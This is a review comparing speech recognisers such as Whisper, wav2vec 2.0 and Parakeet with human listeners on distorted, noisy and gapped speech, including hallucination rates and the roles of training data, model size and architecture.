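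However, wav2vec 2.0 takes the raw waveform rather than log-mel features, and it still tolerated about the same amount of reversal. The agreement between people and machines may therefore have more to do with speech itself than with how either processes it. If most of the information about words lies in fairly slow changes of energy, any good recogniser has to use those changes and will tolerate distortions that leave them intact. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that similar curves are compatible with similar processing but don't prove it.

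Another experiment separated the slow changes from the fast ones. A filter bank splits speech into frequency bands, and the sound in each band b is the product of two parts:

x(t) = Σ a_b(t) · cos φ_b(t), summed over the bands

Here a_b is the envelope, the slow rise and fall in loudness, and cos φ_b is the temporal fine structure, the rapid vibration underneath. Software can combine the envelopes of speech with the fine structure of noise, or the reverse. For both people and machines, using more bands made the words easier to recognise when the speech was in the envelopes and harder when it was only in the fine structure.

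The results for people and machines diverged when noise or silence covered half of the sound. People do fairly badly when the gaps last around a second, because whole words disappear. They can do well with gaps of roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, because they hear part of almost every speech sound. Some recognisers did worst at about 100 milliseconds and best at 50 milliseconds or less. The results for wav2vec 2.0 were the most like the human ones, perhaps because its initial training hides stretches of the input. But Speech2Text was also trained on sound with missing blocks, so training on gaps can't be the whole explanation.

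Adolfi and colleagues took their human curves from earlier studies, which used other sentences, rather than testing listeners themselves, and they compared the shapes by eye. They also reported only about 80% accuracy for the recognisers on undistorted speech, although Speech2Text's developers reported more than 90% on both LibriSpeech test sets. The shapes of the curves are therefore better evidence than their heights. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations*, which tested Whisper on simulations of what people hear through an auditory implant, recommends similar caution. Patterns can be compared across studies, but absolute scores depend on the sentences, the noise and the listeners' practice, which lasted hours in some studies.

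### Compressed speech with silences

The last row of the table describes repackaging, the distortion that separated people most clearly from machines. It has three steps:

1. Cut the speech into windows of length W.
2. Speed up each window by a factor c without changing the pitch, so that it lasts W/c.
3. Add a silence after each window.

The original duration returns when each silence lasts

W − W/c = W(1 − 1/c)

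With threefold compression, each 250-millisecond window holds 83 milliseconds of fast speech and 167 milliseconds of silence. The second step shortens the two-second command to two thirds of a second, and the third brings it back to two seconds. The silences spread the compressed speech out over time without adding any information about the words.

Inserting silences into sped-up speech greatly helps people understand it. Listeners do worst when speech is almost three times as fast as normal and has no silences. They make fewer errors as the silences get longer, until the speech takes roughly as long as it did originally, and more errors after that. Ghitza and Greenberg reported this in 2009, and Adolfi and colleagues list several later studies that found the same pattern.

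Inserting silences into sped-up speech did not help any of the four recognisers. In the main test, Adolfi and colleagues doubled the speed of the speech and varied the ratio of speech to silence from 2:1 to 1:2. The machines made more errors as the silences grew, with no dip at 1:1, where the original duration returns and people benefit most. Other compression factors and window lengths did not produce a recovery either, so the choice of settings does not explain the result.

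Adolfi and colleagues consider three explanations for the human recovery:

- Listeners may use sudden rises in loudness as landmarks. The silences put these rises back at roughly their natural spacing.
- Brain rhythms at about the rate of syllables may divide speech into portions. Fast speech delivers the portions too quickly, and the silences give each cycle time to finish.
- The brain may analyse speech over two spans at once, of roughly 25 to 50 and 150 to 250 milliseconds. When compression damages the short-range detail, listeners can fall back on the longer pattern.

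All three involve some timing mechanism in the listener that the recognisers lack. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that larger models or different training would probably not produce the effect, and that recognisers may need a substantially different architecture.

Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they did not train any model on repackaged speech or compare models of different sizes. All four designs failed in the same way, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be their lack of brain rhythms, but it could also be that all four were trained only on audiobooks. The paper also proposes training recognisers on the distortions to close the gaps, which would make little sense if training could not help.

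Repackaged speech is in fact very different from an audiobook. Adolfi and colleagues describe how far each distortion moves a recording from natural speech with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here the x values are the strengths of the signal at n points and x̄ is their average. The values 1, 1, 1, 1 give G = 0, while 2, 0, 2, 0, which have the same total, give G = 0.5. Inserting silences concentrates the sound in this way and takes it outside the range of the recognisers' training data. People have had no training with repackaged speech either, so their recovery still needs explaining. But a recogniser might fail simply because it has learned to treat a silence in the middle of a word as a cue to a speech sound, such as the brief closure before a "p" or "t".

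The failure also has limited practical importance. Repackaging removes almost nothing from the speech, so a program could roughly restore the original by cutting out the silences and slowing the pieces down again. The result matters more to researchers who want to use recognisers as models of human hearing.

All four recognisers predate Whisper, and no known study has repeated the repackaging test on Whisper or a later system. The closest recent evidence concerns speech timing in general. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) tested Whisper on 73 sentences containing easily confused words. At normal speed, Whisper's WER on the target words was 21.4%. A pattern of timing changes that helped second-language listeners barely improved this, while slowing the whole sentence reduced it to 16.4%. That reduction was only just statistically significant,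 and in one type of sentence. The study suggests that Whisper, like the older recognisers, uses timing differently from people, but it didn't test inserted silences, so it can't show whether Whisper would recover from repackaging.

### A wider set of hearing tests

*The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Weerts, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) compared three recognisers with people on standard hearing experiments. According to Adolfi and colleagues, the experiments included clipping the loudest or quietest parts of the waveform, removing slow or fast changes in the sound, and adding competing talkers.

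Some recognisers resembled people in some tests, but all of them differed markedly from people in spectral invariance (the ability to cope with changes in which frequencies carry the speech), the use of temporal fine structure, and periodicity (the regular repetition that the vocal folds give to a vowel). Weerts and colleagues conclude that none of the systems could stand in for a human listener.

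Weerts and colleagues also found that newer and more accurate systems tended to resemble people more. The self-supervised transformer was relatively close to human listeners, as wav2vec 2.0 was in the experiments with gaps. But three systems are too few to establish a trend, and the tests predate Whisper. They released their tests as an open toolbox, so other researchers can run them on current models.

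### Filling in a missing speech sound

In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren replaced a speech sound in a recording with a noise. Listeners heard the speech as complete, with the noise on top. This illusion, called phonemic restoration, disappears if silence replaces the speech sound, because listeners then notice the gap. It is stronger in real words than in invented ones, and when the noise resembles the missing sound. For example, a hiss can hide a missing "s" better than a missing vowel.

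Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026), in *Under the hood*, looked for something similar inside a large wav2vec 2.0 model and Whisper Large v3. They used 30 long English words and 30 pseudowords with matching endings, such as "taxonomy" and "nastonomy". The final syllable of each began with "m", "n", "r" or "l", and this was the sound they altered. Each item came in five versions:

- the clean recording
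- the sound with equally loud noise added
- the sound replaced by noise
- the sound and its transitions into neighbouring sounds replaced by silence
- the sound alone replaced by silence, with the transitions intact

The transitions matter because speakers prepare each sound while still making the previous one. For instance, the vowel before an "m" changes as the lips begin to close.

At every layer of the encoders, Gessinger and colleagues averaged the vectors for the altered stretch and passed the result to three small networks called probes. The probes were trained on other recordings to identify where in the mouth a consonant is formed, how it is formed, and whether the vocal folds vibrate. For a missing "n", the correct labels are "behind the upper teeth", "through the nose" and "voiced". If the probes still output these labels when the "n" is gone, the encoder has reconstructed something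 about the consonant from the surrounding sound.

Both encoders did this to some extent, and the probes' accuracy rose from the early layers to the late ones. Adding noise did the least harm, followed by silence with the transitions intact and then silence without them. Replacing the sound with noise did the most harm, although noise makes restoration work in people.

Gessinger and colleagues report these differences in log odds, where the odds of a right answer with probability p are p / (1 − p). For the place in the mouth, the advantage of the wider silence over noise was 0.87 in wav2vec 2.0 and 1.49 in Whisper, so the odds of a right answer were e^0.87 = 2.4 and e^1.49 = 4.4 times as high with silence. If the probe was right half the time with silence, it would be right about 29% of the time with noise in wav2vec 2.0 and 18% in Whisper.

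When noise replaced the sound, 74% of wav2vec 2.0's confusions and 56% of Whisper's were with fricatives, hissing consonants such as "s" and "f". This suggests that the encoders processed the noise as speech, whereas listeners treat it as something covering the speech. With the wider silence, the most common confusions were with plosives such as "p" and "t", which contain a brief silence. This fits the idea that the silences in repackaged speech cause recognition errors because they resemble parts of consonants, although the experiment did not test that.

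In wav2vec 2.0, the odds of identifying how the sound was formed were about 2.5 times as high in words as in pseudowords. Whisper's encoder showed no significant difference. Wav2vec 2.0 therefore seems more human, since real words also help people restore sounds. But much of Whisper's information about words is in a separate decoder, and Gessinger and colleagues did not probe the decoder or score the transcripts. Whisper might write "taxonomy" correctly even if its encoder has lost the "m".

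The comparison with people is also indirect because the human experiments measure whether a word seems intact, while the probes measure whether a model's vectors contain clues to the missing sound. A listener who clearly hears a gap in "taxonomy" may still know which word it was. So the study shows that noise disrupts these encoders more than silence does, but not that people would identify more of the missing sounds than the machines would.

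### Different wrong answers

The most direct comparison of errors comes from *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise*, in which Kim, Chernyak and colleagues tested four recognisers on English spoken with a foreign accent. Whisper was at least as accurate as the human transcribers, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially in heavier noise.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a recogniser could replace listeners in measuring how understandable a person's speech is. On their evidence, Whisper could give a talker about the right overall score, but it would be less reliable for showing which words listeners are likely to mishear, which is what a language teacher or speech therapist would want to know.

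Some disagreement is normal, because two listeners don't make identical errors either. A good test would compare how often Whisper agrees with listeners to how often listeners agree with each other. A later database from the same research group, described in Kim, Goldrick and Bradlow's *Large-scale assessment of speech intelligibility*, would allow this comparison. It covers 139 talkers, 114 of them speaking English as a second language. Ten native listeners transcribed 120 sentences from each talker, in quiet and at SNRs from −4 to 8 dB. Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 93% for second-language talkers and from 70% to 95% for native ones. The database includes every transcript, so researchers could calculate how often two people write the same wrong word and how often Whisper writes it too.

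In the noise tests by Patman and Chodroff and by Aldholmi, listeners tended to leave words out, while Whisper tended to write wrong ones.

Aldholmi also sorted the short grammatical words that people and machines left out by type. About three quarters of those the sighted students omitted were quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", or conjunctions. The machines' omissions were spread almost evenly over five types. He concludes that people drop words they could reconstruct from the context, while machines drop faint words. But the machines omitted only three to six words of each type, too few to show that their omissions were evenly spread. His explanation also doesn't fit the students' omissions very well, because "all" and "some" are not always easy to reconstruct.

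### Text that nobody spoke

Hallucination is the extreme case of a recogniser outputting text where a listener would leave a gap. People also perceive speech that isn't there, but in phonemic restoration they fill in only a single sound, inside a word that the rest of the recording supports.

Bayes' rule shows how text can appear without any speech. The probability of a transcript y given the sound x is

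P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

P(y) is how likely the text is before the recogniser receives any sound. P(x | y) is how well the sound fits the text. If the recording contains no usable evidence, P(x | y) is about the same for every y, so the most likely transcript is the most likely text. The model produces an empty transcript only if it has learned to do so for silence. A decoder such as Whisper's doesn't calculate these terms separately, but it behaves in much the same way.

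WER does not distinguish hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. Suppose two recognisers each transcribe ten sentences of ten words. One gets a single word wrong in every sentence, while the other transcribes nine sentences perfectly and replaces the tenth with ten invented words. Both have a WER of 10%, but only the second has invented a sentence. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues therefore introduced a separate hallucination error rate and measured it for more than 20 models. They found that models with a low WER can still produce dangerous hallucinations and that some models with a high WER hallucinate little.

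#### How often it happens

The measured rate of hallucination depends mostly on whether anyone is speaking. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), cited in Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), ran more than 13,000 interview clips through Whisper. Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence that nobody had mentioned. The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, so people with aphasia were more likely to have false statements attributed to them.

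Zolkepli tested models on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The table shows how often each model output words.

| Recording | Clips | Whisper Large v2 | Whisper Large v3 | Whisper Large v3 Turbo | Malay version of Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds without voices | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

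All three of OpenAI's models produced text for every clip, even if only a full stop. The figures for room noise are less precise than they look because they come from 42 artificial clips, and the results for Large v3 and Turbo differ by a single clip. The figures for music and other sounds are based on much more data.

Zolkepli ran the models without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's own software, such as discarding text when the model gives silence a high probability and trying again when the output is very repetitive. The rates would probably be lower with these safeguards. But Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't offer them, so the figures may be realistic for many commercial services.

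The invented text comes from a limited stock of phrases. "Thank you for watching" is typical, probably because Whisper learned from web videos whose captions end that way. Zolkepli collected 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages. A filter can delete these phrases from transcripts, but it will also delete them when somebody actually says them.

Ordinary test collections of speech contain few examples of Whisper repeating itself or writing words that nobody said. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips in which Whisper either repeated something at least six times or wrote words where a speech detector found no voice. The share was 54.7% in AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips of all kinds of sounds, 2.9% in recordings of meetings, and 0.05% in parliamentary speeches. Zolkepli attributes the difference to recording quality, but the amount of speech must matter too. GigaSpeech, which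 also draws on YouTube but has been cut into stretches of speech, had a rate of 0.4%. The search also misses any false sentence that Whisper writes while someone is talking, so the true rates for speech are presumably higher.

#### What sets it off

Silence, music and long pauses are the clearest triggers for recognisers to insert words that nobody said. Missing stretches within speech can also trigger insertions. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the sound in a collection of recordings and counted the words that recognisers inserted.

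| Model | Inserted words | Share from repetition loops |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite Speech 8B | 10,187 | 49% to 57% |
| Granite Speech 2B | 7,689 | 49% to 57% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,353 | 3% |

Whisper Large v3 inserted a fifth as many words as Whisper Small, almost entirely because it got stuck in loops much less often. Excluding the loops, Whisper Small inserted about 7,300 words and Large v3 about 6,700.

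Qwen3, from Alibaba, inserted far fewer words of either kind, and about half of them only completed the grammar of a sentence. Like IBM's Granite, it uses a large language model as its decoder, so a powerful language model doesn't necessarily cause more hallucination. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* attributes Granite's loops to how heavily it compresses the audio before passing it to the language model. That is plausible, but the Granite and Qwen3 models also differ in their training data. The larger Granite model inserted more words than the smaller one, so increasing a model's size doesn't necessarily reduce insertions.

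Repetitive speech can also start a loop. Zolkepli played the models 1,440 clips in which a sound or word occurs a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, Whisper Large v3 Turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as it should have. At the same 5% cutoff, Large v3 did not have this problem.

Atwany and colleagues found that white noise, pitch changes and stretched speech all raise the hallucination rate. The rate was also strongly correlated (0.91) with how far the recordings differed from the models' training data. A model that rarely hallucinates on a standard test may therefore hallucinate more on unfamiliar material, such as emergency calls.

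#### The cost of preventing it

A low hallucination rate is meaningful only if the model still transcribes real speech, because a recogniser that produces no text never hallucinates. The Malay version of Turbo, whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training, had the lowest rates in Zolkepli's test, but it recovered only 41% of the stock phrases when someone really said them, compared with 70% for unmodified Whisper. It also produced no text for 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

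In Zolkepli's tests of five models, those that wrote words over non-speech more often also tended to recover more of the spoken phrases. The correlation was 0.63, which could easily be chance with only five models. A further experiment suggests that this trade-off is avoidable. Zolkepli trained versions of Whisper on both sounds without speech and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, so that they had examples of when to write "thank you for watching" and when not to. The best version wrote words on only 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. On a separate set of real recordings without voices, however, it still wrote words 48% of the time, down from almost 100%.

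Many services leave the recogniser unchanged and put a speech detector in front of it to remove silence that could cause errors. A strict detector may also remove quiet speech, as it did with whispering in *Beyond Word Error Rate*'s test of Qwen. With a less strict setting, Qwen still produced no text from silence and made no more errors on normal speech, so the stricter setting had no measurable benefit, at least for that recogniser.

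## What narrowed the gap: training data, model size or architecture?

Three things changed while recognisers were catching up with listeners. Training sets grew from about a thousand hours of transcribed speech to hundreds of thousands. The largest models grew from tens of millions of parameters to more than a billion. Transformers replaced older designs, and developers paired them with different kinds of decoder.

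The three explanations predict different results. If training data explains the improvement, one design should become much more robust when trained on more speech or more varied speech, and different designs should do about equally well after similar training. If size explains it, a large model should be more accurate than a smaller version trained on the same recordings. If architecture explains it, models of equal size should differ in accuracy on noisy speech even after the same training. Few experiments change only one of these factors, but those that come closest most strongly support varied training data. Size also matters, especially among small models, and the evidence on architecture is mixed.

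### Equal on audiobooks, unequal elsewhere

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper and compared its large version with a large wav2vec 2.0 model that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech audiobooks. Whisper's training data did not include LibriSpeech's training recordings. The table shows some of the two models' word error rates (WER).

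| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 large | Whisper Large v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Newspaper sentences | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 test sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

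The first row alone makes the models look equally good. Radford and colleagues argue that such scores also make comparisons with people misleading. A recogniser trained on audiobooks has been prepared for an audiobook test, but a listener usually has not, so the test measures a different ability in each. In their comparison, LibriSpeech-trained models that matched a human transcriber on audiobooks made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. The best Whisper models roughly matched the person on both, though one transcriber is weak evidence of how accurate people are in general.

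They also added noise to the clean LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 40 dB, where the noise is barely noticeable, many of the 14 beat Whisper. In pub noise below 10 dB, all 14 did worse than Whisper.

Model size alone can't explain these results. The smallest Whisper model has 39 million parameters and a WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech clean, yet on the other recordings it did about as well as the best LibriSpeech-trained model.

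### Effective robustness

A model may do better in new conditions simply because it is better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. They call it effective robustness, the accuracy on new conditions beyond what the standard benchmark score predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

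Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard benchmark, and acc₂ is its accuracy in the new conditions. The function β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same benchmark score reach in the new conditions. Researchers estimate β by fitting a line to the results of many ordinary models.

Both models in the table have a benchmark accuracy of 97.3%. If wav2vec 2.0 counts as an ordinary model, its average accuracy elsewhere, 70.7%, is the prediction for any model with that benchmark score. Whisper averaged 87.2%, so its effective robustness is 16.5 percentage points.

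Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers. Better architectures raised accuracy in new conditions only about as much as their higher benchmark scores predicted. Training on more diverse images was the only change that improved effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond that prediction, on several kinds of natural variation. Some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data gained no effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training a model on a random part of a collection instead of the whole lowers its accuracy but not its effective robustness. For images, the variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Speech may differ, but researchers have run similar experiments on Whisper.

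### Fewer hours, smaller models, cleaner transcripts

Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on random parts of its data. The English results are averages over 12 test sets.

| Hours of training speech | WER, English | WER, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
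| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first 16-fold increase in data removed almost two thirds of the English errors. Another 12.5-fold increase lowered the error rate by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model was too small or trained too briefly to use all the data, or that it was approaching human accuracy and had little room to improve.

Languages with less data had more to gain. Comparing languages, Radford and colleagues estimate that the WER halves each time the training speech in a language increases 16-fold. With H for hours, that means

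WER ∝ H^(−1/4)

A language with 1,000 hours and a WER of 40% would need 16,000 hours to reach 20%, and 256,000 hours to reach 10%.

Increasing model size also brings diminishing returns in English. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) tested every size of Whisper on 14 sets of short recordings. The average WER was 20.1% with 39 million parameters, 13.7% with 244 million and 12.2% with 1.55 billion. The first sixfold increase in size lowered WER by 6.4 percentage points, and the next lowered it by 1.5.

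The researchers' main experiment is the most direct test of the data explanation. They kept Whisper's architecture but replaced its training data, which OpenAI has never published. They collected three million hours of English audio from the web and filtered it down to one million. At every size, the resulting models came within a percentage point of Whisper's average word error rate. Similar data is therefore enough to reproduce most of Whisper's accuracy, without anything special from OpenAI's own collection.

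Filtering the training data mattered more than adding hours. A tiny model trained on two million hours of unfiltered English had a WER of 37.2%. Ngo and colleagues then removed recordings whose transcripts disagreed too much with a machine's transcript of the same audio. This discarded 55% of the data, and the WER fell to 20.7%. Increasing the filtered data from 50,000 to a million hours lowered the WER of a slightly larger model, with 74 million parameters, by only 2.1 points, though that model may have been too small to benefit from more data.

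Variety in the training data also helped. When Ngo and colleagues trained the same model on a mixture of academic speech collections instead of web audio, it did worse on recordings of dinner parties and on interviews with speakers of African American English, neither of which the academic mixture included.

These experiments measured average accuracy on existing recordings. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) instead measured accuracy at set noise levels, using Whisper models trained further on Javanese and Sundanese. For the tiny model in Javanese, adding noise to the training recordings cut the WER at 0 dB from 101% to 91%, but raised it on clean speech from 60% to 65%. SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the sound during training, did not help at 0 dB. So the gain came specifically from training with noise, though the error rates were too high for practical use either way.

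### What the differences between systems suggest

The recognisers that de Oliveira and colleagues tested on noisy speech differ in all three respects.

| System | Transcribed training speech | Parameters | Output method |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 960 hours | 317 million | CTC |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | about 120,000 hours | 600 million | Transducer |
| Whisper Base | about 680,000 hours | 74 million | Attention decoder |
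| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | over 4 million hours | under 1 billion | Attention decoder |

Turbo is a pruned version of Whisper Large v3. The training hours given for it are those of the full model, calculated from the University of Zurich's figure of "over 500 years of nonstop speech". The wav2vec model also trained on about 60,000 hours of speech without transcripts.

Parakeet and the large Whisper models produce text in different ways, yet their accuracy in noise was within about a percentage point of each other and about 24 points higher than wav2vec 2.0's. Both were trained on far more transcribed speech than wav2vec 2.0, recorded in more varied conditions. Whisper Base was also 15 points more accurate than wav2vec 2.0 in noise, despite having less than a quarter of its parameters. De Oliveira and colleagues mention that Parakeet's encoder began with the same self-supervised training as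 wav2vec 2.0, so that method can't explain wav2vec 2.0's lower accuracy.

This suggests that training data mattered more than the choice between a transducer and an attention decoder, but doesn't prove it. Both kinds of decoder use the text produced so far, and wav2vec 2.0 has nothing comparable, so perhaps any decoder of this sort would have closed much of the gap. Parakeet and Whisper also may not be independent. Zolkepli notes that Whisper was the teacher model for Granary, a speech collection that appears to be the source of Parakeet's training data. If so, Parakeet was partly trained to reproduce Whisper's transcripts and could have gained some of the benefit of Whisper's decoder.

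Radford and colleagues suspected that the decoder made Whisper more robust, but said it was unclear how much it contributed. They suggested testing this by adding a language model to an encoder like wav2vec 2.0. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) allows a similar comparison, because one version uses a language model as its decoder and another uses CTC. On all but the very noisiest recordings, the language-model version got at most 10% of characters wrong in every group of languages. The CTC version stayed below 15% in languages with at least ten hours of training speech. The decoder seems to help, but the accuracy of CTC with enough data does not collapse in noise as wav2vec 2.0's did.

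### A hundred kinds of corruption

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested many more models on 114 kinds of difficulty, including noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, accents and distant microphones. For each condition, the study subtracted a model's WER on clean speech from its WER in that condition, then divided the result by an estimate of how much the condition damaged the sound, so that failures on less damaged recordings count for more. The scores below are therefore not percentages, and lower scores are better.

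| Model | Output method | Everyday noise | White noise | Rooms and echo | Accents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v2 | Attention decoder | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | Transducer | 4.2 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 4.2 | 3.2 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 15.9 |
| Whisper Base | Attention decoder | 8.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 19.0 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 42.4 |

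The overall score leaves out deliberate attacks, against which wav2vec 2.0 did better than Whisper.

The two Parakeet models help answer the question that de Oliveira and colleagues' test leaves open. They are the same size, but one has no text decoder. They scored the same in everyday noise and less than a point apart overall. The model without a decoder, Parakeet CTC, produces text in the same way as wav2vec 2.0, yet its score in everyday noise was less than a quarter as high. The lack of a text decoder therefore can't explain most of wav2vec 2.0's weakness. Parakeet is more than three times as large, though, so size could explain part of the difference.

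Shah and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their data. Across all the models, they found that larger ones tended to be more robust and that the number of training hours had only a minor influence. Larger versions also did better within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, which is good evidence that size matters. The finding about hours is weaker because all the Whisper sizes were trained on the same collection. Their robustness differs greatly at the same number of hours, which makes hours look unimportant. The number of hours also doesn't reflect what the recordings contain. Shah and colleagues note that wav2vec 2.0 lacked robustness despite its 60,000 hours of additional speech, and they attribute some of Whisper's strength to sounds such as film soundtracks in its training data.

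The benchmark has no human scores, and its SNR never falls below 10 dB, so it is better for comparing models with each other than for judging how closely any of them matches a human listener in a noisy bar.

### Better hearing or better guessing

A recogniser can improve in noise by extracting more from the sound or by making better use of context. For two candidate words, the contributions multiply:

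odds after hearing = strength of the sound evidence × odds from context

A recogniser that identifies sounds poorly can still score well on a test with predictable sentences. Suppose that, in noise, the sound alone makes "lights" only twice as likely as "rights". After "turn the kitchen", context might favour "lights" by 50 to 1. The combined odds are then 100 to 1, and the recogniser is right 99% of the time. In a list of random words, context favours neither word, so the same recogniser is right only 67% of the time.

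Machines compare less favourably with listeners when there is less context, but they still do respectably. On sentences that were hard to predict, large Whisper models were slightly behind listeners in Hoffner and colleagues' test and ahead of them in Patman and Chodroff's steady noise. The recognisers of the 1990s made about eight times as many errors as people on similar material, so machines have become much better at recognising the sounds themselves.

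Testing easily confused words, such as "pill" and "peel", also limits the help from context. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Whisper made more errors on such words than over the whole sentences, where its word error rate was 17.1%. In about 71% of its errors on these words at normal speed, it transcribed the other word in the pair.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports what happens when silence replaces 30% of a recording, which leaves a model only context from which to guess the missing words. The WER of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the newest model in the comparison, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, and that of Whisper Large v3 rose from 7.8% to 36.8%. Both increases are about 29 points, close to the share of the sound that was missing, so neither model restored many of the lost words. The WER of wav2vec 2.0, which has no text decoder, rose by 27 points,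 but it had fewer correct words to lose and lost a larger proportion of them (39%, compared with 31% for Qwen3), so context helped a little. When the experimenters added noise at 0 dB instead of removing sound, Qwen3's WER rose by less than three points. Since Qwen3 is so poor at replacing missing speech, it must get most of its accuracy in noise from the sound that remains.

### How much speech a child hears

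People reach their accuracy with much less speech than the models do. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) estimates that adults address between 700 and 4,000 hours of speech to a child by the age of four, or 8 to 44 million words, depending on the community. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives a separate estimate, from research on American families, of 10 to 33 million words by the age of three. At the same speaking rate, that would be about 900 to 3,000 hours, which agrees reasonably well with the first estimate.

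The original Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, 170 to 970 times as much as the four-year-old heard. Parakeet was trained on 30 to 170 times as much as the child heard. When Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on only 3,405 hours, which is within the range for the child, it got 30.5% of English words wrong.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The estimate for children leaves out speech they overhear. Whisper's training data covers dozens of languages, and only about 438,000 hours of it are English speech with English transcripts. The listeners in noise tests were also adults, who have heard more speech than small children have. Someone who hears three hours of speech a day has heard about 27,000 hours by the age of 25, though this is still only about a sixteenth of Whisper's English total. However, small children learn without transcripts. They can see who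 is talking and what about, and they can ask questions, which may help them as much as many hours of recordings would.

More data has brought machines close to human accuracy, but they still learn less efficiently than people. This matters most for languages and situations without much training data.

### Are newer systems still becoming more robust?

Newer recognisers make fewer errors in noise. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, noise at 0 dB raised Qwen3's WER from 4.7% to 7.4% and Whisper Large v3's from 7.8% to 12.1%. Qwen3 was more accurate both with and without noise, but both models' error rates rose by about 55%, so this test gives no sign that Qwen3 handles noise itself any better.

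Larger models are no longer always more accurate. In the same study, Whisper's WER on Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% for the small model to 13.2% for the medium one, then rose to 19.0% for Large v3. Half of the largest model's errors were inserted words. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. They found that accuracy still improves predictably with scale, and that languages and dialects with little data benefit. Increasing model size may now help more in those languages than in English.

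*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* concludes that the design of the encoder matters more than the size of the language model. Models that compressed the sound heavily did worse when parts of it were missing, though their training data also differed from that of the other models. But size did make a difference in the Granite models, the only pair that shares an encoder, where the larger language model reduced the WER on recordings with missing sound from 43.4% to 38.4%.

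*StableToken* (2025) gives better evidence that design matters. It replaces the component that turns sound into a sequence of codes for a language model. Systems with the old and new components did about equally well on clean speech, but in the hardest noise at 0 dB the new one cut the WER from 29.9% to 20.3%. The change in architecture therefore improved effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues rarely saw in their work on images.

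Audio language models are not necessarily as robust to noise as the best recognisers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four of them with a two-step system in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a text-only language model answers. In babble at 0 dB, the two-step system lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy, depending on the task. The audio language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most accurate at judging sentiment in quiet, at 90.4%, but fell to 80.2% in the babble, below the two-step system. The voices were synthetic, and the much newer models that have since replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash may do better.

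Some recent recognisers built on language models still produce text when a recording contains no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, tested four of them on recordings of noise alone, and they produced words for 25% to 36% of the files. A version trained to estimate how uncertain the sound was produced words for only 4.5%.

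## Why can a change that listeners barely notice mislead a recogniser?

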